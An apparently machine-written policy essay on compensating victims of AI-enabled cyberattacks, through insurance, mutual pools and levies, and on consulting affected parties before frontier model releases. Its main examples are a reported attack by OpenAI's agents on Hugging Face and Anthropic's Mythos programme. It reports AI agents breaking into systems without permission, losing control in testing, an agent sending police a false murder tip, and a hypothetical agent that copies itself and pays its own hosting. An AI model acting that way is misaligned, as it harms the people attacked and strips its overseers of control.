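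Victims may sometimes have nobody to sue. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California could identify OpenAI as the owner of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He contrasts this with a hypothetical agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays for it from its own digital wallet. Nobody has documented such a system, but its victims would need a fund that pays them without first identifying who is responsible.

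### Open weights and bankruptcy

A developer has little control over downloaded copies of its model and may earn nothing from them. If it had to pay for all the harm they caused, it might stop publishing its models. Kahn's article raises this as a possible drawback of strict liability. Defenders could then lose access to useful models. In Hugging Face's investigation, an open model did work that the commercial ones refused to do.

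Strict liability could apply only to models above a certain level of capability, or developers of open models could pay a fixed levy instead of unlimited damages. If liability leads a developer to withdraw a model that does more harm than good, that is a reasonable result. But if American developers withdrew their models, people could still download foreign ones, and American victims might struggle to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the United States.

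Kahn's article also warns that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to build its own product so that it can control how people use the model.

A company can't pay for a loss larger than its assets. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. The average cost to society is $50 million a year, but the developer can lose only $2 billion, so its own average cost is $2 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $10 million a year would be well worth the money to society, but the developer would spend more on it than it saved.

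An article in Lawfare proposes making all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. The proposal is modeled on state insurance guaranty associations, which pay claims when an insurer fails. Each developer would have a reason to watch the others, and victims would have more companies to collect from. But a careful developer would have to pay for damage caused by a careless competitor that it may have had no power to control.

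### Insurance in autumn 2026

Insurance could provide some of this money, but the available policies are small. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* article in the Hindustan Times. Insurers that specialise in AI estimate that the largest developers are building up potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would cover 0.5% of a $10 billion loss.

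George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sold it. The developers do have ordinary liability and cyber policies, though brokers and insurers warn that AI claims could exceed those policies' limits.

Insurers have few past AI losses to base prices on, and one fault could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $10 million. If all the clinics rely on the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average yearly cost is the same, but an insurer with $100 million in reserves could cover the independent losses and would be bankrupted by the shared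 failure.

Some insurers are also reducing the cover that businesses already have. Most ordinary policies neither include nor exclude AI, and the broker Aon puts more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks in this "silent" category. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reported in January that major insurers were beginning to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for agents. A clinic that uses a chatbot to answer patients could lose its cover for the chatbot's mistakes.

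Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes these exclusions. Nick Studer, who heads its insurance brokerage, told leading insurers that the exclusions would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh plans to advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposes them.

Even a small insurance policy can make a developer safer if the insurer tests the model first and requires better safeguards. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover executives' personal liability for a safety problem that staff had reported internally. This would press executives to fix problems, but it might also lead them to discourage staff from writing problems down.

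For the largest losses, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers a mutual insurer for developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support. With a catastrophe bond, investors might put $500 million into a trust and receive interest from a developer. If a specified disaster occurred, the trust would release the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose it. Otherwise, they would get it back when the bond ended. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, but the trust could not pay more than $500 million.

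### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers, owned by the companies it insures. The article describes courts as slow and poorly equipped for AI cases, most of which end in settlements instead of expert investigations. The mutual would set safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI risks, and Trout works there, so both have a commercial interest in this market.

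Developers would pay premiums into a common fund. Many mutual insurers can also require members to pay more after a year of heavy claims, and a mutual for frontier AI developers would probably need that power because it would start with little money and few members.

In ordinary liability insurance, the insurer pays once a court finds the policyholder liable or the parties settle. If the mutual worked this way, the clinic would still have to prove its case or persuade the developer to settle. The mutual could instead pay a fixed amount when an independent investigator found that a member's agents had broken into someone's systems. Victims would receive money sooner, but the amount might be well above or below their losses.

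Sharing losses through a mutual insurer gives its members a reason to monitor one another. If five developers share a $1 billion loss equally, each pays $200 million, so each has a strong interest in how the other four run their tests. But the developer that caused the loss also pays only $200 million, which weakens its reason to be careful. The mutual would therefore have to charge riskier members more and refuse to insure the riskiest. A developer could then leave, unless the law required it to be insured.

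Mutual insurers have improved safety before. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe America's first fire mutual, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. It spread better methods of preventing fires and encouraged people to build in brick. The American nuclear industry's arrangement is a closer parallel for AI. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, plant operators set up an institute through which they inspect one another's plants, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the results when it sets premiums.

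Inspections would be harder to arrange among AI developers than among neighbouring power companies, which seldom compete for the same customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do compete, and an inspector from one could learn how another trains its models. The mutual could employ its own inspectors and give members only their conclusions. Regulators would also have to stop established developers from using safety standards to keep out new competitors.

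### Nuclear accidents, oil spills and vaccine injuries

Three American schemes already pay for harm that ordinary lawsuits handle badly.

| Scheme | Where the money comes from | What a claimant must show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability pool | Insurance for each site, then payments from every reactor's operator | That the accident caused the loss; fault is not required after a serious release | About $15.5bn per accident |
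| Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | Mainly a tax on oil, plus money recovered from polluters | That the spill caused the loss and the polluter hasn't paid | $1bn per spill under the 1990 law |
| Vaccine Injury Compensation Program | Tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents | A listed injury within a set time, or proof that the vaccine caused the injury | $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death |

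The nuclear scheme dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress extended in 2024 for another 40 years. Since January 2024, operators of large reactors have needed $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all of these operators contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, a limit regulators set in 2023. With about 95 reactors, these contributions could total roughly $15 billion. Operators pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

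An oil polluter is strictly liable for clean-up and damages up to a legal cap, but the cap doesn't apply if the polluter was grossly negligent. The trust fund can pay for an urgent clean-up immediately and recover the money from the polluter later. It also pays claims the polluter hasn't settled within 90 days. It can pay even when nobody knows where the oil came from, so a similar fund for AI would solve the problem of Lopez's ownerless agent.

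The oil fund's income depends on a tax that Congress has let lapse more than once. In 2020 Congress extended the tax at nine cents a barrel, but only until the end of 2025. The fund is also too small for the worst spills. Victims of the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010 benefited because BP, the company responsible, was rich enough to set aside $20 billion for claims, which it agreed to do under pressure from the White House.

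The vaccine programme deals best with causation. Its table lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must appear. If a claimant's injury and its timing match the table, the court presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Claimants generally have to apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer. It has paid more than $5 billion since 1988.

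A table for AI might make a developer presumptively responsible if code from a cyberattack on a hospital matched code that its model had produced in the previous 72 hours. Such a table would be hard to keep up to date because attackers change their methods, whereas vaccine injuries take similar forms from one patient to the next.

### A $5 billion loss under three arrangements

Suppose attackers use one developer's model to shut down thousands of clinics, which together lose $5 billion. The figures for the pool and the levy are invented.

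- Policy: the developer has $50 million of insurance, the limit of Munich Re's cover.
- Pool: the developer has $500 million of insurance. Six developers, including the one responsible, then pay up to $600 million each in four yearly instalments.
- Levy: developers pay 1 per cent of their combined revenue of $150 billion into a fund each year. They have done so for two years when the attack occurs.

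| Money available for claims | Policy | Pool | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $0.05bn | $0.5bn | $3.0bn |
| After one year | $0.05bn | $1.4bn | $4.5bn |
| After four years | $0.05bn | $4.1bn | $5.0bn |
| Still unpaid after four years | $4.95bn | $0.9bn | None |

The policy alone pays the clinics one cent for each dollar they lost, and they must try to collect the rest from the developer. A rich developer might be able to pay, but only after years in court, and some of the clinics would have closed by then.

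The AI developers' pool eventually pays 82 per cent of the $5 billion loss, and falls short because it has only six members. After an accident of the same size, the nuclear pool would pay $500 million from insurance and collect the other $4.5 billion from the operators of about 95 reactors, or about $47 million per reactor. To raise the same $4.5 billion, the six AI developers would have to pay $750 million each.

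The levy pays in full for an attack after 16 months, but if the attack came one month after the levy began, the fund would hold only $125 million. Paying the $5 billion would also leave nothing for a second attack. A government loan, repaid from later levies, could cover both gaps.

The levy gives developers the weakest reason to be careful because safe and dangerous companies pay the same rate. The oil fund reduces this problem by recovering money from polluters, and an AI fund could do the same. A sensible arrangement would combine all three. The developer's own insurance would pay first, the fund would quickly pay for losses beyond that, and the pool would refill the fund. The developer at fault would repay as much as it could.

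### What followed the attack on Hugging Face

None of these schemes existed for AI when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 28 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers to build cyber defences. Because he asked for computing power, not cash, that request is closer to the developers' usage credits than to compensation.

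Delangue told CNN on 31 July that he was having "good conversations" with OpenAI. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, took his remarks as a hint that Hugging Face was too small to fight a frontier developer in court. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not agreed to provide the $100 million. If a well-known technology company has to rely on goodwill, a small clinic is even less likely to negotiate a payment.

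A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI instead, filing its case in San Francisco on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST claims that OpenAI knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, took or used data and introduced malicious code, in breach of California's computer crime law. The group relies on the state's new rule to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy.

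Even under that rule, LASST has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, although the company didn't realise its agents were responsible until after the attack. LASST also wasn't the company attacked. It says it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. It wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order safer development practices. Such an order could protect future victims, but it would not compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

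On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. He also describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these were cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out for a problem every major developer had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

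Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return any money or property it gained through unfair competition. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement separately. Either way, the penalties would go to public treasuries, not to Hugging Face. In mid-November, IBTimes UK reported that no court had yet ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law.

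Other plaintiffs have also focused on preventing future harm. On 12 November, a group of non-profits sued five developers to stop them from developing more advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

The federal government has gone further on repair than on compensation. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had attempted visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder, the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose such incidents and help the affected organisations repair any damage. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI companies. Under this order, an organisation could get help restoring its systems but no compensation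 for the income it lost while they were down.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. The bill could give a company in Hugging Face's position a clearer claim, but the company would still have to pay its lawyers and wait for the court to decide.

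## Consulting the people a release will affect

If a developer consults a clinic before a release, the clinic can explain that its X-ray machines run on old software and that it would need six weeks to protect them. If the clinic is heard only when it sues the developer after an attack, it can tell the court how the release harmed it, but the information about its machines comes too late to help.

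Consultation can reveal such problems in time. But people use the word for several practices, some of which give the clinic no chance to speak.

### Four forms and three tests

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June that is good at finding flaws in hospital software.

| Form | What the developer does | What the clinic can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying | Tells the clinic the release date | Get ready |
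| Briefing | Explains what the model can do and answers questions | Get ready with a better idea of what to protect |
| Asking for views | Asks what could go wrong, then decides alone | Ask for six more weeks |
| Giving a say | Lets a panel of hospitals postpone the release by up to six weeks | Press for the delay through its representative |

Notifying and briefing people is useful because it lets them prepare. A warned hospital, for example, can bring in extra staff. But a developer that has only briefed people doesn't know what they think. Giving people a say binds the developer to what they decide, though the decision can be a narrow one. A developer might decide alone when to release a model but let each software project decide how many reports of flaws it receives a week.

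Three tests help to judge any of these:

- Timing: did it happen early enough to change the release?
- Inclusion: did it reach the people likely to bear the harm?
- Effect: can anyone point to something it changed?

A meeting two days before 1 June would fail the timing test because the clinic needs six weeks. If small clinics have the oldest machines, meeting with only the largest hospital chains would fail the inclusion test.

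It is harder to judge whether a consultation had any effect. People may agree with the developer's plan, so a consultation that changes nothing isn't always a sham. The developer can show good faith by publishing what people asked for and why it refused any requests. *Lost in Translation* (2025) looked for similar evidence in governments' handling of public comments on AI. A senior US official said his agency had "listened to concerns" about open-source AI, but neither his speech nor the agency's report showed what difference the comments had made. The Australian government, by contrast, matched public concerns to specific measures, including a temporary group of experts to design safeguards.

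Confidentiality makes the effect of consultation harder to trace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) invited comments on its draft, but its working group promised not to publish individual responses. This promise may lead people to write more frankly, but it also prevents them from seeing whose comments were adopted.

A policy can also change after a consultation without reflecting what people said. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents revise a draft policy to reflect representatives' opinions. The agents' instructions call for "real changes", usually a shift of at least ten percentage points in one priority, unless the current policy is clearly favoured. An agent could therefore change the draft even when the representatives had given it little reason to. A developer that wants to show its consultation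 had an effect should be able to link each change to something people told it.

### Who knew about Mythos Preview before the launch

Anthropic notified the maintainers of some flawed software before announcing the model. The programmer Simon Willison found that OpenBSD had fixed its 27-year-old flaw on 25 March 2026, 13 days before the announcement. The maintainers had time to protect their users, but a report about one bug gave them no say in the release.

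Before the limited release of Mythos, Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on how the model could help both attackers and defenders, according to a company official cited in The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI*. *The Zero-Day Monster*, a newsletter article, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held a call in the week before the launch with the heads of five AI companies and two security firms about how to respond if models came to favour attackers. Neither account mentions any change to the launch as a result.

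Julie Guirado, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning non-profit, complained in Persuasion (2026) that Anthropic had decided alone what to do about the danger. She also wrote that no regulator was notified in advance. That seems to conflict with the reported briefings if she meant before the release, but she may have meant before Anthropic built the model. Her main complaint holds either way, because briefing officials does not give them a say in the decision.

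The launch partners had more influence. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* that the partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements that initially governed Project Glasswing. We can trace this change to the people consulted, but it may have hurt others, because a partner that found a flaw could not freely warn a hospital outside the programme.

Anthropic loosened the terms in May so that partners could share findings with other companies, government agencies, maintainers, journalists and the public. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that the change came amid political criticism, including a letter from Congressman Josh Gottheimer. Anthropic said it made the change because the programme had matured. The criticism may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

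Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, object that the 12 technology and finance companies and 40 other organisations in the programme included no civil-society group or labour union. They run an alliance of groups that want to hold AI companies to account. They welcome Anthropic's warning to others and acknowledge the argument that a cybersecurity problem needed a cybersecurity response. But they argue that attacks on this scale would also affect elections, jobs and public services, and that the companies Anthropic chose stand to profit from rapid AI development.

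Their complaint is strongest on the test of inclusion. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, so maintainers had an organisation close to them in the programme. Patients, hospital staff and small clinics had no comparable representative among the named partners. But a group that campaigns on AI may not know which hospital machines are hard to update, so a health workers' union or an association of small clinics would be more useful for that.

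Scorah and Petras propose that campaigners pool their funding, write a joint set of policies and build secure channels for employees who want to raise concerns. These steps would give developers better-organised groups to consult, but wouldn't oblige anyone to consult them.

| Group | Form | Timing | Inclusion | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD's maintainers | Notifying | Before the announcement | Directly exposed | None known; they fixed the flaw |
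| Senior US officials | Briefing | Before the limited release | Responsible for exposed government systems | None known |
| Launch partners | A say in some terms | At or before the launch | Exposed, but mostly well defended | Confidentiality agreements |
| Civil-society groups and unions | None reported | None | Many members exposed | None |

Anthropic still had time to consult more widely after April because it had kept the model from the general public. It released Fable 5, a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5, only in June. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing that month, it wrote that it had first worked closely for several weeks with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It did not say what any of them had persuaded it to change.

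Federal vetting could provide a regular time to consult the people a release will affect. President Trump signed an order in June under which developers can let the government examine advanced systems for up to a month before release, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). But the vetting is voluntary and concerns national security, so a clinic, for example, would still depend on officials to think of its problems.

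### The European Parliament hearing

On 6 May, the European Parliament held a hearing on the risks of Mythos with officials from the European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic did not attend, citing the "short notice" of the invitation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Parliament, called its absence "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

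Anthropic did not attend the hearing, but it had briefed Commission representatives on the model's cyber capabilities and risks, as Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis had confirmed two days earlier. At the hearing, the Commission argued that existing EU rules could protect organisations that applied them properly, and lawmakers disagreed, according to the news site NL Times. Without Anthropic there, lawmakers couldn't put the question to the company that knew the model best.

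The hearing took place 29 days after the announcement, too late to change the limited launch but early enough to affect a general release. Short notice is a reasonable excuse for missing one meeting, but a company that announces a model too dangerous to sell can expect questions from lawmakers and could have someone ready to answer them.

Anthropic attended a later hearing but sent a representative named Greenberg instead of its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, whom the committee had requested. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Van Sparrentak told Politico that Anthropic clearly "doesn't care about Europe". Greenberg told lawmakers that Anthropic welcomed its cooperation with the Commission and ENISA. Even a well-attended hearing only briefs lawmakers unless the company uses what it hears to reconsider its plans.

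### The argument for consultation

One premise of the argument is that affected parties know their own weak points. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 suspected flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent were in fact high or critical. How much a flaw matters depends partly on how people use the software, which its maintainers and users often know better than an AI developer does.

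The people a release will affect don't know about every danger. OpenBSD's maintainers missed a flaw in their software for 27 years, and a clinic can't foresee what an unreleased model will be able to do. The developer therefore has to brief people before asking for their views, or it will hear only about the dangers they already know.

Another premise is that affected parties did not agree to the risk. Unlike a customer, a patient whose hospital runs vulnerable software has not accepted the developer's terms. This premise is better treated as a reason to hear people out and explain the decision to them than as a requirement to get everyone's consent. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking each of them, and if every affected person had a veto, nobody could release anything. The reason to consult is strongest when the risk is large and the people who bear it gain little from the release.

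The last premise is that plans made without the affected parties fail in practice. For example, a developer might send a project more reports than its maintainers can handle. Asking the maintainers first is easier than finding this out afterwards. The evidence for this premise comes mostly from individual cases, and plans made with all the affected parties can fail too.

These premises are good reasons to ask people about practical matters they understand better than the developer, such as how fast they can install a fix. The case for letting outsiders decide whether to release a model is weaker, because that decision also depends on the model's abilities, its benefits and what competitors are about to do.

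### Leaks, delay and representation

Wide consultation could reveal dangerous details. If each person consulted has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten people and 63 per cent with a hundred. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Anthropic may have limited outside testing partly to reduce this risk and partly to avoid bureaucratic delay.

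Anthropic kept the group involved with Mythos small, but a mistake in its publishing system still exposed the model's existence in late March, and Guirado notes that unauthorised users later got access to the model itself. These incidents suggest that the people a developer consults are not the only possible source of leaks, though they don't show that consulting more people would have been safe.

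A developer can often ask a useful question without revealing much. For example, a maintainer can estimate how many reports a project could handle each week without seeing any exploits. For more sensitive questions, the developer could use a confidential panel of ten people from hospitals, utilities and software projects. Members would learn which kinds of system were at risk but would not receive attack code. Because the panel was confidential, members couldn't check their answers with colleagues, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had listened. After the release, the panel could publish its advice and the developer's replies, leaving out anything still dangerous.

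Delay is a more serious objection to consultation when attackers are about to get a similar model. Suppose, in this invented example, that a developer gives defenders its model 26 weeks before attackers have one as good, and the defenders fix 100 flaws a week, or 2,600 in total. If the developer first spends two of those weeks consulting them, leaving 24, they have to work about 8 per cent faster to fix as many. If the consultation makes them 20 per cent faster, they fix 2,880. But if the head start is only four weeks, consultation uses up half of it, and defenders have to work twice as fast to fix as many. A developer should therefore consult while it is still testing the model, instead of adding a separate stage at the end.

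Nobody can speak for everyone, and even people who do the same work can disagree. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux computers, cut its deadline for publishing flaws from 90 days to 30 in August 2026, because most of its maintainers who met the old deadline did so within the first month. In a mailing-list thread, *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Coopersmith, 2026), another developer, Sebastian Pipping, said he hoped other projects would not copy the change. He did not want a 30-day deadline for his own work, especially when several reports arrived close together. CPANSec, the security group for a large library of Perl software, chose an even shorter default of 14 days but lets maintainers ask for more.

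Standing representatives could at least make such disagreements known before a release. Hospital associations, unions and software foundations could each choose someone for a two-year term, and the developer could vet them in advance so it wouldn't have to find people during an emergency. The organisations should be able to replace their representatives, who may otherwise grow close to the developer. They should also report disagreements among their members instead of settling on one view that few of them hold.

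Conflicts of interest would remain. The Linux Foundation is an obvious choice to represent maintainers, but it works with many large technology companies, including Anthropic, and received money through Glasswing. A volunteer who wanted Anthropic to send fewer reports might prefer to tell the company directly.

### What maintainers asked for

By late May 2026, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. A high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Other maintainers wanted reports sooner and asked for findings that nobody had checked. Anthropic had sent out 1,129 of these by then, including 175 that Mythos Preview rated high or critical.

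Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with each project, which helps because a single rule would have suited only one of these groups. It also generally accepts maintainers' judgement of how severe a flaw is. Neither practice applies in the usual way to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Maintainers therefore have some say in how Anthropic treats them, but not in which models it releases.

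Maintainers have more control over reports they opt in to. According to Help Net Security, those who join OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, can specify what to test, which inputs to treat as hostile, how to rate severity and what kinds of patch would be useful. This lets them correct some mistaken assumptions before the scanner sends them a report.

Some maintainers have been pleased with the results. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans that people from Alpha-Omega ran with Mythos on two Apache projects. The foundation's security team found the results specific and well reasoned, and went from asking whether to use such scans to asking how to use them well. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation recalls that Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux kernel developer, was sceptical at first but later called some AI-written patches "pretty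 good".

Apache and the Linux Foundation both received money from Anthropic and have more staff than a project with one volunteer. Their praise is good evidence that the reports can be useful, but it doesn't show that a typical maintainer is coping with them. By 2 November, maintainers had responded to 71 per cent of the reports on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. Most of the flaws were still unpatched, so maintainers were still short of time to make repairs.

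The dashboard doesn't separate projects that agreed on a pace from those that didn't, so we can't tell whether the agreements led to faster patches. Anthropic could find out by comparing how long similar flaws took to fix in the same project before and after an agreement.

### Two ways to shorten a deadline

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, recently consulted software vendors before deciding when to disclose the flaws it finds. It wanted vendors to fix flaws faster, and it asked for comments from those it sent the most reports, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

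The vendors worried most that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their methods. They also warned that a harsh deadline might make them fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones reported by others. Some vendors that couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying.

Project Zero then decided to shorten the deadline in stages, from 90 days to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The phased schedule addresses the vendors' main worry, so the consultation probably influenced it, although Project Zero may have planned a gradual change anyway. The team still ended the extra 30 days that vendors used to get for distributing a patch, and it will publish details of a flaw on the set date even if the flaw remains unfixed.

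Anthropic gave maintainers only 46 days' notice of its 30-day deadline for serious flaws. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that this may put more pressure on maintainers, but does not mention asking them about it first. Anthropic may have asked them privately. Some maintainers had told the company in May that they needed more time, so it at least knew of the problem.

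Google's Project Zero consulted vendors about the general rule and then removed most case-by-case negotiation, because it was finding too many flaws to negotiate over each one. Anthropic left more room to negotiate individual cases, including extensions and an agreed pace. A large vendor may prefer Project Zero's approach because it can plan for a fixed date a year away, while a volunteer who falls ill may be better off with Anthropic's because the deadline can be extended. Project Zero's consultation was also only partly inclusive, since it asked the vendors with the most reports but not the hospitals that would have to install the patches.

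Security specialists disagree about both changes. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned after Google's announcement that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. By then, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025.

### Asking the general public

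Governments consulted the public about rules well before AI companies did. *AI-Voyager* (2026) lists several examples, including a website that helped non-experts comment on proposed US federal rules and a Finnish project that gathered public ideas for a law on off-road traffic. Taiwan used Polis, a tool that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements and looks for statements that all the groups support. *AI-Voyager* also cites researchers who warn against superficial participation and against taking people's ideas while giving them nothing in return.

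Anthropic used Polis in 2023 in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. A constitution here is a list of principles that a company uses to train a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles and vote on them. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a public constitution, about half of which overlapped with the company's own. It then trained one model on each constitution.

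The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful, but the public model showed less social bias. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes this as a sign that developers could make AI training more democratic without making models worse. But it notes that the chosen principles governed the model for everyone, including people who disagreed with them.

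The experiment had a small but traceable effect on a real release. Before launching Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle about respect for disability rights to the model's constitution, based on what the public said in this research. The participants had no say in whether or when Anthropic would release Claude 3, or in who would get access to it.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. The teams reported that people's opinions often changed, that those with poor internet access were hard to recruit, and that polarised groups struggled to agree. In August 2025, OpenAI published its own survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. It compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found broad agreement. Where people disagreed, OpenAI adopted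 some changes and rejected others.

This is the best recent evidence that public input can alter a frontier developer's decisions, but it concerns what a model will say to its users. There is still no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which public input delayed, narrowed or stopped the release of a frontier model.

Surveys of the general public are also a poor way to find the people most exposed to a particular release. If one adult in 5,000 looks after hospital software, a random sample of 1,000 people has an 82 per cent chance of including none of them. A developer that wants to know how long hospitals need to install a patch would learn more from ten of those specialists than from another thousand randomly chosen adults.

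## Who gets early access and who is left out

When a developer gives a model to some defenders first, it also chooses who will be ready when attackers get a similar one. For example, a developer may learn from a consultation that hospitals need six weeks to protect their machines. The hospitals can do much more in that time if they, or the companies that write their software, can use the new model to search for flaws.

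The access gap is the difference between the people exposed to a model's risks and those allowed to use it in their own defence. It differs from ordinary commercial exclusivity. If one hotel chain has sole use of a model that sets room prices, its competitors may lose customers, but they are in no new danger. A bank that can't use a model for finding software flaws is worse off, because criminals may eventually turn a similar model against it. One test is whether the outsider would be safer if nobody had built the model, which is true of the bank but not of the other hotels.

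Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview. Some probably wanted protection and some a competitive advantage. Many may have wanted both, since a bank that repairs its systems early may also attract customers from banks that haven't.

### Giving defenders a head start

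Differential access means controlling who can use a model's cyber abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It has three main forms.

| Approach | Who gets access | What kind of model it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | One no more capable than open models people can already download | Criminals can use it too, with little oversight |
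| Manage access | Vetted users, in tiers | One with medium or high risks | Vetting is complicated and delays honest users |
| Deny by default | A few selected defenders | One that could give a small gang the skills of a state's hackers | Most defenders go without |

To decide who gets early access, a developer first measures what the model can do, for example on a scale from 0, for no cyber skills, to 6, for the skills of a well-funded state. A model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another counts as a 5, because an attacker will use it for what it does best.

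The developer then chooses defenders by two criteria. Criticality is how much damage would follow if someone broke into the organisation. Maturity is how well the organisation protects itself and how quickly it could put a new tool to use. Three groups deserve priority:

- Keystone defenders, such as the makers of operating systems, are both critical and mature. One repair by them can protect millions of users.
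- Low-maturity critical actors, such as many water and electricity companies, matter just as much but lack the staff to use the model well.
- Force multipliers, such as independent security researchers, are less critical themselves but can find flaws in software that many others use.

Before giving any organisation early access to an advanced model, the developer should check that it has reasonable security, monitors how its staff use AI and has no history of malicious behaviour.

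These checks reduce misuse, but they also tend to exclude the organisations that most need help. A hospital with old machines and one computer technician, for example, will look like a risky customer. Strict limits can also leave most defenders unprepared if a hostile state steals the model or builds its own. The chosen defenders become more attractive targets, because a criminal who steals an employee's password may gain access to the model.

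### How access to Mythos widened

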